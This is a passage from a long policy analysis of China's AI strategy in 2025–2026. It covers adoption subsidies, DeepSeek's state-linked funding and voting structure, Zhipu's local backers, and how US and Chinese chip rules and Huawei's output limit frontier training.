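| Shanghai, July 2025 | Renting computing power | 30% of the rent | 600 million yuan |
| Shanghai, July 2025 | Using another company's language model | 50% of the contract, up to 5 million yuan | 300 million yuan |
| Beijing E-Town, July 2026 | Buying model services on the zone's platform | 65% of the price | Not given |
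| Shanghai, July 2026 | Turning a factory into a model for others | 20 million yuan | Not given |

If a Shanghai manufacturer signed a 4 million yuan contract to use one of Zhipu's models, the city could pay 2 million of it, and Zhipu would gain a customer that might not have paid the full price. Procurement helps more directly, as with Zhipu's deal in Hangzhou. Pilot projects also let developers find out what goes wrong when a model is used outside the laboratory.

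This support is far too small to pay for frontier research. If Shanghai spent all 300 million yuan on contracts at the 50% rate, it would support 600 million yuan of sales. Even if Zhipu won every contract, that would be less than a fifth of its research spending for 2025, before the cost of serving the customers. Other cities have their own schemes, and AI News reports that Hangzhou planned 250 million yuan of computing subsidies. But a laboratory would have to collect this money city by city, while a large training run needs a lot of computing power in one place.

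Another weakness of computing vouchers is that they lower the cost of chips but do not relieve the shortage, as an analyst quoted in OODA Loop's *China offers AI computing vouchers to its underpowered start-ups* pointed out. Graylin and colleagues found that text models and general assistants have so far earned little in China, and that a growing share of the laboratories' revenue comes from abroad. AI+ can help keep an AGI laboratory in business, but it has to find most of its training budget elsewhere.

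### The rush to install DeepSeek

In early 2025 local governments rushed to adopt DeepSeek's models. Seeing that the company was in favour was enough to persuade officials. The rush looked like a success for adoption, but it began months before the State Council set its AI+ targets, and Thome found no announcement that the central government would itself use DeepSeek.

DeepSeek also made AI more practical for state bodies to adopt. The best earlier models were either foreign or closed, which made them risky or expensive for these bodies, according to Trivium China's *Chinese state institutions rapidly adopt DeepSeek* (2025). A city could run DeepSeek's open-weight R1 on its own machines and keep its data there. Senior figures in several cities told their staff to use it when making decisions, according to The Star's *Local officials in China told to use DeepSeek AI* (2025).

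By early March, less than two months after R1's release, the Chinese think tank Zhiding counted 72 provincial and city governments that had "fully deployed" DeepSeek. The south-western city of Guiyang used it for a chatbot, the non-emergency complaints hotline and an emergency dispatch system. Beijing introduced an "AI civil servant" that helped people register companies and fill in forms at any hour. Shenzhen trained its staff and assured residents that they could still reach a human around the clock.

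The political scientist Jeffrey Ding gives a much less flattering account in ChinAI's *Shallow, Narrow, and Slow*, based on reporting by the Chinese technology site Leiphone. Many of these governments, and many state-owned companies, had bought "all-in-one machines", servers with DeepSeek already installed, which suited organisations that weren't used to renting software online. China's cloud utilisation rate is about 28%, compared with roughly 60% in the United States, according to figures in DigiChina's forum.

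Sales of the machines soon collapsed. In early March sellers received hundreds of enquiries a day, but from April they received little more than ten. Among the leading vendors, Leiphone found only one repeat customer, a research institute that bought two more machines. Vendors often announced that an installation was finished before they had adapted the system to the customer. Salespeople who gave demonstrations at hospitals found that the managers had no questions. Ding concludes that many early buyers wanted to be able to say they had adopted DeepSeek.

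Established hardware companies with good connections to state buyers, such as H3C and a subsidiary of Inspur, sold the most machines. They could install the open-weight models without buying anything from DeepSeek. The rush made DeepSeek well known among city governments, but it probably didn't pay for much research.

Leiphone's evidence comes mostly from salespeople and covers only one way of using the models. It also dates from mid-2025, and the government now gives a much more positive account. Xinhua's *China Focus* (2026), published on 1 December, cites an NDRC figure that AI has reached more than 80% of China's key industries, and reports more than 30 national bases for testing applications. The article doesn't explain how the NDRC measured AI's reach. If an industry counts as reached when one office uses a chatbot, the 80% figure is compatible with everything Leiphone found.

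### Whether AI+ can succeed

In September 2025 Sheehan weighed whether AI+ would succeed and leaned towards expecting it to fail. Earlier programmes worked when local governments had money to spend and private investors quickly followed. By 2025 both conditions had weakened. Government revenue had fallen from about 25% of GDP in 2015 to a projected 19%, largely because cities were selling less land. Investment in Chinese AI companies had dropped from about $25 billion in 2021 to $8.6 billion in 2024, partly because the crackdown on technology companies had made investors cautious. RAND's *China's Techno-Industrial Strategy in the Xi Era* also finds that tighter local budgets left less room for subsidies after 2021–22.

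Sheehan also thought the technology itself would be hard to adopt. Ten years earlier, a nail salon could join the internet economy by taking orders and payments on a phone, but putting AI into a factory's production line takes skilled staff or a specialised start-up to do the work.

The richest cities, however, still have money, and most of the engineers and factories are there. AI+ gives officials some political protection if an experiment fails. Sheehan thought the most valuable measures might cost almost nothing, such as opening public data to developers or encouraging judges to let them train on copyrighted works.

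Investors have returned since then, but much of their money has gone to companies that build models. DeepSeek's $15 billion in October 2026 was far more than all the investment Sheehan counted for 2024. Private investors are now paying for the frontier research that AI+ was never designed to fund, but this money doesn't help a factory that needs someone to connect a model to its machines.

Rebecca Arcesati of the German think tank MERICS suggests that labour productivity growth in each industry is a better test than the rate of adoption (Arcesati, in *China's next five-year bet on AI*). If productivity doesn't rise, officials may start to wonder whether today's AI is good enough, and trying more capable models would be an obvious next step.

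### Adoption as a way to build AGI

Johnson's point that adoption and frontier research support each other holds even if officials care about only one of them. One aim of Beijing's 2024 AI plan, in CSET's translation, was to "use applications to feed back into large model technology iteration". MIIT's software plan promotes AI programming tools, which could have a similar effect.

Qian found in *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement* that state-backed laboratories use the language of AI+ to justify research aimed at AGI. For example, the Shanghai Innovation Institute reported a system that discovered more than 100 new neural network designs in two days, and presented the work in terms of AI+ adoption targets. An American laboratory would probably have called it a step towards recursive self-improvement.

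People who think Beijing puts adoption first can fairly reply to Johnson that a side effect of adoption isn't Beijing's strategy. That reply is less reassuring to someone worried about how capable Chinese models will become, because a coding agent built for banks can also help with AI research.

### What changed in 2026

Most of the case that Beijing puts adoption first dates from 2025, and Chinese AI policy can change quickly. In 2023 Baidu had to wait months for permission to release its chatbot publicly, but by early 2025 city governments were competing to install chatbots. ChinaTalk judged that the sceptic won its debate, but warned that this verdict reflected the situation at the time. It would reconsider if the government or large investors began concentrating resources on AGI and talking about it differently.

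The five-year plan of March 2026 changed the language a little. Qian thinks readers could safely take 通用人工智能 to mean general-purpose AI in 2017 but no longer can. Qian also points out that Zheng Nanning, the professor who briefed the Politburo at its April 2025 study session, is interested in AGI and imagines it as machines that act in the physical and social world. Rinehart used the same session as evidence that Beijing wanted applications. Xi's published remarks support Rinehart, but the leaders evidently chose a lecturer who took AGI seriously.

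Even so, Qian calls Beijing "AGI-curious, not AGI-pilled", meaning interested but not convinced. Policy since March fits that description. Caixin Global's commentary *Why Beijing Is Playing It Safe With AI* (2026) found the plan's tone on AI "remarkably subdued", and in October a State Council meeting again called for innovation driven by applications. The export rules of autumn 2026 fit less well, since a government that only wanted AI to be widely used would have less reason to withhold any of it. But fear of losing commercial know-how could explain the rules as well as a belief in AGI could.

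Loke kept her view after the Shanghai conference in July 2026, writing in the collection by Graylin and colleagues that Beijing's commitment to openness implicitly rejects the idea of an arms race in which a lead of a few months decides everything. The revisions have come mainly from other writers. Qian wrote in an essay, published by ChinaTalk about a year after its staged debate, that the older reading is becoming harder to sustain. A 2026 essay in The Wire China, where Loke had made her original case, calls it a "misconception" to infer from Beijing's focus on deployment that China isn't "AGI-pilled".

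That essay cites the strength of Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2, which is good evidence that Chinese laboratories haven't given up on the frontier. ChinaTalk and Brookings had already accepted that some founders want AGI. Strong models from Moonshot and Zhipu demonstrate the companies' abilities, but they aren't evidence that Beijing has moved money or chips away from its factories to help them.

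## Who funds the companies and who controls them

DeepSeek received state money for the first time in 2026, when state-linked investors supplied about a fifth of the roughly 156.5 billion yuan it raised but got almost none of the votes. If Beijing were using the company to pursue AGI, it would probably have paid for much of the work and taken some control in return. Zhipu took government money earlier, when it had fewer alternatives.

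### DeepSeek's two funding rounds

DeepSeek raised about 51 billion yuan in June, including 20 billion from Liang Wenfeng himself. Sinocism (2026), a newsletter on Chinese politics and business, lists Tencent at 10 billion, the battery maker CATL at 5 billion, and NetEase, JD.com and IDG Capital at 3 billion each. The National Artificial Intelligence Industry Investment Fund, the only state investor named in the round, invested 1 billion, or about 2% of the total. Fortune (2026) describes this fund as one of the vehicles leading Beijing's work on AI.

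Before the terms were known, Lazarus (2026) wrote in *DeepSeek and China's AI boom are increasingly powered by state money* that DeepSeek's first outside investment "came from the Chinese government". This was misleading about the proportions, since Liang himself invested twenty times as much. The headline described the next round more accurately.

DeepSeek sought another 50 billion yuan in July and raised about 105.5 billion in October. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* (2026) attributes the increase to overwhelming demand. People who spoke to The Information, an American technology publication, cited the rising price of Nvidia's best chips and worries about an AI bubble. These explanations are compatible, since a company that needs chips and fears investors may soon lose interest has good reason to accept their money while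 they are offering it.

According to a Chinese summary of The Information's report, state investors supplied about 27% of the October funding and 19% of the total for both rounds. The table lists the main state investors.

| State-linked investor | Business | June 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| National AI fund | Government investment fund | 1 billion yuan | 1 billion yuan |
| China Mobile | Telecoms | None | 8 billion yuan |
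| Citic Securities | Stockbroking | None | 8 billion yuan |
| China Life | Insurance | None | 5 billion yuan |
| China Telecom | Telecoms | None | 3 billion yuan |
| CICC | Investment banking | None | 2 billion yuan |

DeepSeek hasn't confirmed any of these amounts, but they can be checked against the company register. All the October investors except the national AI fund put their money into one holding vehicle, and STAR Market Daily's *DeepSeek，千亿融资落地* (2026) gives each investor's percentage of it. Tencent reportedly paid 10 billion yuan and owns 9.5653% of the vehicle, so the vehicle took in about 104.5 billion. Adding the national AI fund's 1 billion gives the reported total of 105.5 billion. Each of the other October amounts in the table is the investor's registered percentage of the 104.5 billion.

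The investors in the table supplied 27 billion yuan in October, a little under 26% of the round. Adding a fund linked to SMIC, a chipmaker with large state shareholders, raises the share to 27%, so The Information may have counted it too. Any such figure is approximate because Citic Securities has private shareholders as well as a state parent, and some state money may have come in through private funds. For example, one fund run by the investment firm Monolith includes money from Zijin Mining, whose largest shareholder belongs to a county government.

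### Why the money brought so few votes

The holding vehicle is a limited partnership, a common structure for investment funds. The limited partners supply the money and receive the profits, while a general partner makes the decisions. The general partner is Hangzhou Chengce, a small company that owns 0.0001% of the partnership. Liang owns 99% of Chengce. Chengce also runs the vehicle that DeepSeek used for its June investors.

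China Mobile paid 8 billion yuan for 7.65% of an investment vehicle that owns 17.27% of DeepSeek, which gives it a claim on about 1.3% of DeepSeek's profits. Liang's company decides how the vehicle votes its 17.27% at DeepSeek shareholders' meetings, always as a single block, and neither China Mobile nor Tencent has a vote.

The national AI fund is the exception because it bought its shares in DeepSeek directly in both rounds. Chuanguan News's *梁文锋股权被稀释* (2026) reports that the fund now holds 0.3925% of the company. The table compares the state's share of the money, the profits and the votes. It counts the SMIC-linked fund as a state investor and assumes that votes are proportional to registered shares.

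| Measure | State's share |
|---|---|
| Money raised in June | 2% |
| Money raised in October | 27% |
| Money raised in both rounds | 19% |
| Claim on DeepSeek's profits | About 5% |
| Votes at shareholders' meetings | About 0.4% |

The state's claim on DeepSeek's profits is much smaller than its share of the money invested because the investors paid a high price. The October round valued the company at 615.5 billion yuan, so 105.5 billion yuan bought only about 17% of it. The state's share of the votes is smaller still because of the partnership.

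Liang's exact share of the votes is less certain. He holds 25.6% of DeepSeek directly and controls another 24.3% through the two investors' vehicles, for a total of just under half. Another partnership, Ningbo Cheng'en, holds 49.7%. IT Home's *DeepSeek新一轮千亿级融资落地，梁文锋保留绝对控制权* (2026) puts his total economic stake, direct and indirect, at about 67.4%, which is possible only if he owns roughly 84% of Ningbo Cheng'en. If he also decides how it votes, which seems likely, he controls 99.6% of the votes in DeepSeek.

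Liang could insist on these terms because investors were competing to get in. The Standard's *China's DeepSeek closes over US$7 billion funding with unusual deal structure* reports that the June investors also had to accept a five-year lock-up, which ends early only if DeepSeek lists. STAR Market Daily found that investors in the October round who asked for better conditions were generally told the terms were not negotiable. They also received little information about the company. DeepSeek vetted the list of people behind each fund and turned down at least one person whom several funds had wanted to bring in.

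Some state investors stayed out because their own rules didn't let them invest through such a holding structure, and DeepSeek didn't change it for them. This is good evidence that state investors, at least as a group, had no special power over the terms. If the government had regarded DeepSeek as its own AGI project, it would hardly have let the structure keep its funds out.

DeepSeek may not have chosen its investors entirely on its own, though. Officials in Zhejiang reportedly screened would-be investors in 2025. According to the fuller transcript of his meeting in May, however, Liang said DeepSeek had carefully picked the investors whose interests were closest to its own and who most wanted it to succeed, because not everyone wanted that.

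### The national AI fund's direct stake

A 0.39% stake carries negligible voting power, since a shareholder needs more than a third of the votes to block a change to a Chinese company's articles of association. But a small stake can carry rights beyond its votes, as ByteDance's 1% golden share does.

There are two plausible reasons why the national AI fund got direct shares when nobody else did. It may have wanted legal rights in the company, such as a right to information, a board seat or a veto over certain decisions. Or, like the state investors who stayed out, it may have been unable to invest through someone else's partnership, and DeepSeek may have made an exception because the fund would have been awkward to refuse. The second reason is enough to explain the arrangement. There is no public evidence of a board seat or veto, but shareholders could have agreed to either by contract, and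 it wouldn't show up in the company's registered ownership percentages.

### What the state investors were paying for

About 28 billion yuan is a large sum for Chinese research, more than half of what the city of Beijing set aside for all science and technology in 2026. Some of it will presumably fund the AGI research that Liang has said comes before revenue, and the investors knew his priorities. In this narrow sense, Chinese state capital now helps fund the pursuit of AGI. This weakens the argument that small budgets count against Matthew Johnson's view that AGI is central to the Chinese government's strategy.

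However, most of this money came from companies with their own commercial reasons to invest. China Mobile and China Telecom sell cloud computing to businesses, and a closer relationship with DeepSeek would help them do that. Citic Securities is preparing DeepSeek's stock market listing and earns fees if the company goes public. It would also profit if its DeepSeek shares rose. China Life, an insurer, has to invest its customers' premiums. These companies invested through the same vehicle as Tencent and the phone maker Vivo, and received no voting rights.

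The national AI fund is the only one of these investors whose main purpose is to carry out AI policy, and it supplied 2 billion yuan over the two rounds, about 1.3% of the total. Even its investment doesn't look much like the venture investing that Beijing has been trying to encourage. In an official briefing translated by CSET, the government announced a national venture capital fund that would "invest early, invest in small companies, invest long-term". It also wanted the bodies that assess state venture investors to give them more time. DeepSeek was already famous and worth around 350 billion yuan when the national AI fund invested.

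China Mobile differs from an ordinary private investor, though, because the Party appoints the heads of the large state companies, and a state-owned company's Party committee discusses major decisions before the board makes them. Executives didn't need an order to see that investing in China's most admired AI company would be politically safe. According to STAR Market Daily, many of the investors, state and private, said one reason they invested was to support Chinese AI models.

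In May 2023, three years before any state fund invested in DeepSeek, Liang said the company was going to build AGI, so the goal didn't come from state investment. The investment could still have given the state some influence over how DeepSeek pursues AGI, but in October the company had more willing investors than it could accept. If China Mobile had threatened to withdraw, DeepSeek could probably have replaced it with another investor.

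### Liang's "single cent"

Liang's remark that the government won't give DeepSeek "a single cent" seems to conflict with this list of shareholders. The leaked transcript dates his meeting to 20 May 2026. If he meant that DeepSeek would never receive state money, he was wrong, because the national AI fund invested 1 billion yuan within a month.

Liang's remark probably meant that the state wouldn't rescue DeepSeek if it failed. In ChinaTalk's account, he was talking about that possibility, and this reading fits with his point that the company has to sell something to survive. He must have known at the meeting roughly who was about to invest, because STAR Market Daily reported in July that the vehicle for the first round had been set up in mid-May. But an investor who buys shares at a high price expects a return and hasn't promised to cover later losses.

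ChinaTalk also warns against taking the remark literally, since the Party has so much more power than a small laboratory, and suggests that Liang wanted to assure investors he would manage their money soundly. That seems right, because they had reason to worry that a founder who puts AGI first might count on someone else to pay the bills. But Liang could not have known whether the government would let DeepSeek collapse. City governments and hospitals have installed its models, and it has become a source of national pride. Officials might well decide to save it for those reasons, though the shareholder list doesn't show whether they would.

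### Zhipu's local government backers

Local governments invested in Zhipu when it was much weaker than DeepSeek is now. In March 2025 the company announced three investments within about three weeks. A group that included funds owned by the city of Hangzhou invested more than 1 billion yuan. Huafa, a company owned by the city of Zhuhai, invested 500 million, and a development zone in Chengdu invested 300 million. The total of at least 1.8 billion yuan was more than half of what Zhipu spent on research and development that year.

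Zhipu's city investors mattered more to it than China Mobile's 8 billion did to DeepSeek, because Zhipu was losing money, had not yet listed and, unlike DeepSeek, had no founder with a hedge fund. City investors usually want something for their city, such as a local office, jobs or a project officials can show visitors. Zhipu's 61 million yuan deal for city projects in Hangzhou came two months after the Hangzhou funds invested. The timing may be a coincidence, but a city that owns part of a supplier has a reason to give it work.

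Even so, state customers could not have paid for Zhipu's research. In 2025 it cost more than four times the company's revenue, so investors had to supply most of the money. The Hangzhou deal would have covered about 2% of the research cost.

The stock market has since become a more important source of funding for Zhipu than the cities. The company's January 2026 listing in Hong Kong raised enough to fund just over a year of research at the 2025 rate. In September it raised 33.5 billion yuan, more than eighteen times the total of the three local investments of March 2025, and it hopes to raise more in Shanghai. As this money replaces city funding, Zhipu depends less on any one city, though it still needs customers for its models.

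Local governments helped Zhipu when it needed cash. That gave Tang Jie one more reason to mention national strategy in his letter, but it doesn't show that officials chose AGI as the company's goal. A city fund can invest because it wants a famous company to open a local office, without caring whether the company ever achieves AGI.

### MiniMax and private money

MiniMax relies more on private and foreign investors, including the sovereign wealth funds that bought shares in July 2026, and on consumers who pay for its apps. According to National Business Daily, its revenue grew 159% in 2025, but it still lost US$251 million after adjustments for items such as changes in the accounting value of investors' shares.

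Yan Junjie promised to work without pay until MiniMax achieves AGI, and he did so while foreign investors were funding the company. This counts against the view that Chinese companies adopt the goal to attract state money. He may have hoped to impress those investors, but in that case the pressure came from the market rather than from Beijing.

### Control without shares

The state can also influence these companies without owning shares in them, and this is as true of MiniMax as of Zhipu. Officials can delay a chatbot's release, investigate a company or summon its founder. Ownership figures therefore understate the state's power. In 2020, for example, nobody could have predicted from Ant Group's ownership that regulators were about to stop its share sale.

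The Party also has a presence inside private companies. Its constitution requires a Party organisation in any company with at least three Party members, and China's Company Law requires the company to provide the conditions for that organisation's activities. These organisations take part in major decisions at state-owned companies but have no such legal role at private ones, where their activities vary widely. Some mostly hold study sessions and social events, while others keep officials informed about what the company is doing. There is little public information about what they do at DeepSeek, Zhipu or MiniMax, so their existence alone is weak evidence that the Party directs research there.

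Government buying, by contrast, rewards a company for doing what officials want. This should affect Zhipu more than DeepSeek, because a city that wants Zhipu to adapt a model to its hospitals has to pay for the work, whereas most of the cities that rushed to install DeepSeek's models didn't need to pay DeepSeek. If anything, state orders pull a laboratory towards applications, because engineers working on a city's complaints hotline have less time for research such as continual learning.

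Regulators can use licences and investigations to keep a model off the market, but they can't order researchers to discover a new method. They can make some kinds of work safer or more rewarding than others. The Shanghai exchange's guidance for AI companies offers a mild incentive to lead a national AI project, which is one of the ways an unprofitable developer can qualify to list.

The state's strongest leverage over DeepSeek at the moment is its power to approve or refuse the company's listing. Yicai reports that DeepSeek plans to submit its prospectus around the end of 2026. A listing would end the June investors' lock-up early and make it easier for staff to cash in their options. Many people around Liang therefore have a financial interest in staying on good terms with the securities regulator, even though it has no vote in the company.

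The listing would also make DeepSeek's relationship with the state easier to see. A prospectus has to describe who controls the company, who sits on its board and what government subsidies it has received, so it should show whether the national AI fund has a board seat or a veto. It would not show private instructions from officials or an informal understanding about what DeepSeek should work on.

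## Chips and computing power

DeepSeek raised money in 2026 faster than it could spend it on chips. In May Liang Wenfeng told investors that spending 20 billion yuan on chips that year would be a triumph for his purchasing department, and the company's two funding rounds brought in nearly eight times as much. The United States restricts which AI chips Chinese companies can buy, and Beijing limits how many of those they can import. Beijing wants the companies to use Chinese chips, but Huawei can't make enough of them.

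### Why one model takes so many chips

Training adjusts a model's parameters little by little as it works through trillions of words. No single chip can hold a large model. The 2.8 trillion parameters of Moonshot's Kimi K3 take up 2,800 gigabytes when stored at one byte each. Huawei's best chip has 144 gigabytes of memory, so storing the parameters alone would take 20 of them, and training also needs memory for intermediate results. Time is the bigger problem, because a model that 50,000 chips can train in three months would take one chip 12,500 years.

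The chips therefore share the work and must keep exchanging results before any of them can continue. If the connections are slow, expensive chips sit idle. Dong Longfei of the Chinese chip designer Moore Threads compares this to an orchestra, where 256 good musicians still have to play together. *WAIC 2026“超节点”密集登场 国产AI基础设施迈向系统级竞争时代* (杨, 2026) quotes him from the Shanghai AI conference in July, where Huawei showed a system that links 1,024 of its Ascend 950 chips into something like one computer.

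Training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of linked chips, according to the research group Epoch AI. A million chips scattered among small data centres can run trained models for customers, but they are of little use for training frontier models.

### Two governments' rules

The table draws on ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026), Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China* and more recent reports. The Financial Times and Reuters reported the two Chinese decisions of 2025, which Beijing did not announce.

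| Date | Government | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | US | Requires licences to sell advanced AI chips to China |
| April 2025 | US | Halts AI chip sales, then lets the H20, a weaker Nvidia chip made for China, resume three months later |
| September 2025 | China | Tells large technology companies to stop buying another Nvidia chip made for China |
| November 2025 | China | Bars foreign AI chips from new data centres that receive state money |
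| December 2025 | US | Agrees to let approved Chinese customers buy Nvidia's H200, with 25% of the proceeds going to the US government |
| January 2026 | US | Begins to review H200 applications case by case |
| August 2026 | China | Issues import licences for the first H200s, to ByteDance and Tencent |
| November 2026 | US | Requires licences for data centres anywhere that rent large amounts of computing to Chinese companies |

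The H200 permission led to few sales at first. *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals* (Quaggin, 2026) reports that in July 2026 Jeffrey Kessler, who runs US export controls, told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had reached China. Kessler had pressed his staff to approve sales faster, according to The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*.

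Sales then picked up briefly. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026) puts them at $2.4 billion in Nvidia's third quarter, for licensed products of the Hopper generation, which includes the H100 and H200. At a guessed price of $30,000 each, that would be about 80,000 chips. In November Nvidia said it had stopped shipping them to China, and it left them out of its forecast.

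James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reports that ByteDance and Tencent each had US permission for up to 100,000 chips, but that Beijing's import licences required most of these to stay outside mainland China. The companies can still train on the chips abroad, as many Chinese companies already did with rented ones. TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* describes how Megaspeed, a Singapore company, filled data centres across South-East Asia with billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips and sold the computing time to Chinese technology giants.

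The US rule of 19 November targets this arrangement. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the rule requires a licence when a data centre, or a group of linked ones, provides Chinese-owned companies with more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". An H100 counts for roughly 16,000 units, so the limit is about 750 H100s, far fewer than frontier training takes. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. Exporters also need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, with an exception for American-owned users.

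A Chinese company may now need US permission to use chips abroad that the Chinese government won't let it import. The US policy may tighten further. The Commerce Department bureau that issues these rules, BIS, unusually said that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written this one (BIS, 2026). At a Senate Banking Committee hearing on 3 December, the Republican chairman, Tim Scott, demanded an end to both smuggling and remote access (Hendrix, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*, 2026). Nvidia's CEO, Jensen Huang, had by then conceded that some of the company's chips had ended up in China, according to Gioino's *‘Troubling and potentially telling’* (2026).

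Huang argues that restrictions could give Huawei a protected market at home, while Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, wants the United States to sell China neither powerful chips nor the equipment to make them (EconoTimes, *NVIDIA’s Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls*, 2026). These positions conflict less than they appear to, because restrictions could hold back Chinese laboratories for the next few years and still leave Huawei stronger after that.

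### DeepSeek's chips and an American laboratory's

Liang told his investors that DeepSeek had computing power equal to about 20,000 of Nvidia's H-series chips. Most had arrived in the previous month or two, and more were on the way, nearly all from Nvidia. Huawei had also promised the company 16,000 Ascend 950s. These rough figures come from the leaked transcript that Huxiu published.

He estimated that the largest American models use about 800 billion of their parameters for each word they process, compared with tens of billions for the largest Chinese ones. He said training a model that big would take 50,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips or 200,000 Ascend 950s, not counting chips for research.

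The table gives these amounts in H100s, assuming that Liang's "H" means the H100. Epoch AI rates an Ascend 950 at about half an H100, and Liang counts four Ascend 950s as one GB300. By these two ratios, a GB300 is worth about two H100s, but the chips' published specifications suggest a little over three.

| Computing power | Equivalent in H100s | Multiple of DeepSeek's stock |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's stock, May 2026 | 20,000 | 1 |
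| 16,000 Ascend 950s promised by Huawei | 8,000 | 0.4 |
| Training one model of the largest American size | 100,000 to 170,000 | 5 to 8.5 |
| An American laboratory, if DeepSeek has a twentieth as much | 400,000 | 20 |

The last row is based on Liang's own summary of DeepSeek's position, not on a count of any laboratory's chips. In his summary, DeepSeek trails the Americans by a year or two while using a twentieth of their computing power. The row above is a better guide to what DeepSeek can do. A leading American laboratory could devote at least five times DeepSeek's entire stock to a single model, while DeepSeek also had to use that stock to serve customers and run experiments.

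DeepSeek has bought more chips since May. Liang hoped to train a model with about 150 billion active parameters, starting at the end of 2026 at the earliest. It would still be less than a fifth the size of the American models.

The difference in spending is also large. ABC News cites an International Energy Agency estimate that five big technology companies invested more than $400 billion in 2025 and would invest 75% more in 2026, or about $700 billion. At that rate, it would take them less than twelve days to spend as much as DeepSeek raised in 2026, about $22 billion.

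Alibaba is a fairer comparison because it also builds data centres for customers. By mid-2026 it had spent about $27 billion, half of its 380 billion yuan plan. The five companies would have spent roughly $750 billion from the start of 2025 to mid-2026, an average of $150 billion each, which is more than five times Alibaba's spending. Their total includes spending unrelated to AI, such as on warehouses, so the true ratio is probably somewhat lower.

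### What Huawei can supply

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026 and Nvidia 5.9 million. Nvidia's chips are also much more powerful, so its output would have the computing power of about 23 million H100s and Huawei's that of about 880,000, less than 4% as much. Huawei would therefore have relatively little computing power to divide among its customers. These figures don't compare China with the United States, because Nvidia sells worldwide and China has other chipmakers.

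The main shortage is of high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips placed beside the processor to feed it data quickly. Huawei has been using up a stockpile of foreign memory. Epoch AI thinks Huawei's output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028 if it had to rely only on Chinese-made memory.

About half of this year's Huawei chips are a version of the Ascend 950 with slower memory, designed to read users' requests rather than to train models. Epoch AI expects only about 320,000 of the version with fast memory. If training an 800-billion-parameter model required that version, it would take more than three-fifths of the year's supply.

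Liang is more optimistic. He expects production to hold China back for about three years but doubts that it will still do so in five. He puts Huawei two years behind Nvidia, while Epoch AI puts it four years behind. Part of the difference is that Epoch AI compares single chips while Liang compares whole systems, in which Huawei makes up for weak chips by linking more of them. Even if Liang is right about production, Chinese laboratories could have enough chips in 2031 but still have worse ones than their American competitors.

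### Attempts to train on Huawei chips

The best-known case of official pressure involves DeepSeek. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that, after R1's success, the authorities had encouraged the company to train its next model on Huawei chips. Huawei sent engineers to help, but DeepSeek could not complete a successful training run. It went back to Nvidia chips for training and used Huawei's for running the finished model, which is easier. The release slipped by months. If the report is accurate, the official push to use Huawei chips was partly responsible, along with slow data labelling.

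V4 followed in April 2026. The brokerage Soochow Securities (东吴证券) wrote that Huawei's chips had "taken part" in training V4 Flash, the lighter version, which could mean anything from a few experiments to most of the work. It also wrote that DeepSeek was still adapting V4 Pro for training on Chinese hardware. In May Liang still described moving the whole training process to Huawei as unfinished.

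He thought the software problem was nearly solved. Most AI programs rely on Nvidia's CUDA software, and rewriting them for other chips is laborious. DeepSeek uses a programming language called TileLang, which lets its engineers write much less code and, he said, slows a chip by only 1 or 2%. He expected everyone to see within a year that Huawei's software worked and that production was the only remaining problem. DeepSeek's investors were less sure. According to ChinaTalk, they asked more questions about training on Chinese chips than about anything else.

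Zhipu had less choice about which chips to use, because the United States put it on a trade blacklist in January 2025. It can't legally buy American chips without a licence, which officials are likely to refuse. A year later it announced that it had trained GLM-Image, an image generator, entirely on Huawei hardware. Image generators are far smaller than frontier language models, but Meituan has since trained LongCat 2.0, a large language model, on Chinese chips alone. Chinese laboratories can clearly train models on domestic chips, but it is uncertain how much time and money they lose by doing so.

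### Speed or self-reliance

At Epoch AI's rough prices of $40,000 for Nvidia's chip and $20,000 for Huawei's, Liang's 50,000 GB300s would cost $2 billion and his 200,000 Ascends $4 billion. He allows five years for Nvidia hardware and three for Huawei's, so the annual cost would be $400 million for Nvidia and about $1.3 billion for Huawei, excluding the extra electricity for Huawei's chips. The Huawei price is only Epoch AI's assumption, and a Chinese buyer may pay far more than $40,000 for Nvidia's chip. Liang said that even 50 billion yuan would not be enough for a model of that size.

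A company that wanted AGI as soon as possible would therefore buy Nvidia's chips whenever it could. Liang came close to saying this when he told the investors that Chinese chips would struggle to replace Nvidia's in a normal market, and have a chance only because nobody can get enough of the American ones. According to ChinaTalk, he also said that DeepSeek could "acquire some noncompliant chips", presumably ones sold in breach of US rules, and so needed Huawei's chips less than the big internet companies did. DeepSeek was buying the 16,000 Ascends mainly to help Huawei improve its software and attract other developers.

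DeepSeek is thus helping national self-reliance without bringing AGI much closer, at least for now. Liang said the 16,000 chips could train a current-generation model but not a next-generation one. He may agree with the self-reliance policy, since he spoke of a "historic mission" to free China from Nvidia. He also has a motive of self-interest, because DeepSeek will need another supplier if Washington succeeds in cutting it off from Nvidia.

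Beijing has a reason to restrict imports of Nvidia chips. The US government has changed its policy on chip sales several times since April 2025, so a laboratory that depended on Nvidia could lose its supply halfway through a project. A state that wanted AGI in ten years might reasonably accept slower progress now to secure a chip supply that other countries cannot cut off, but one that expected AGI in two years would surely let its laboratories import every H200 that Washington was willing to sell. Beijing's restrictions are therefore good evidence that it does not think AGI is imminent, but much weaker evidence about its long-term aims.

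The distribution of scarce chips is also evidence against a state-led rush to AGI. Huawei gave DeepSeek 16,000 Ascends and, by Liang's account, promised each of the internet giants more than 100,000. Beijing granted its first H200 licences to two of those giants. The giants have far more customers than DeepSeek and can pay for more chips, so a government concerned with adoption, or an ordinary market, would distribute chips this way. Liang complained that China divides its resources among too many developers, while the Americans concentrate theirs in three.

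### Whether scarcity helped

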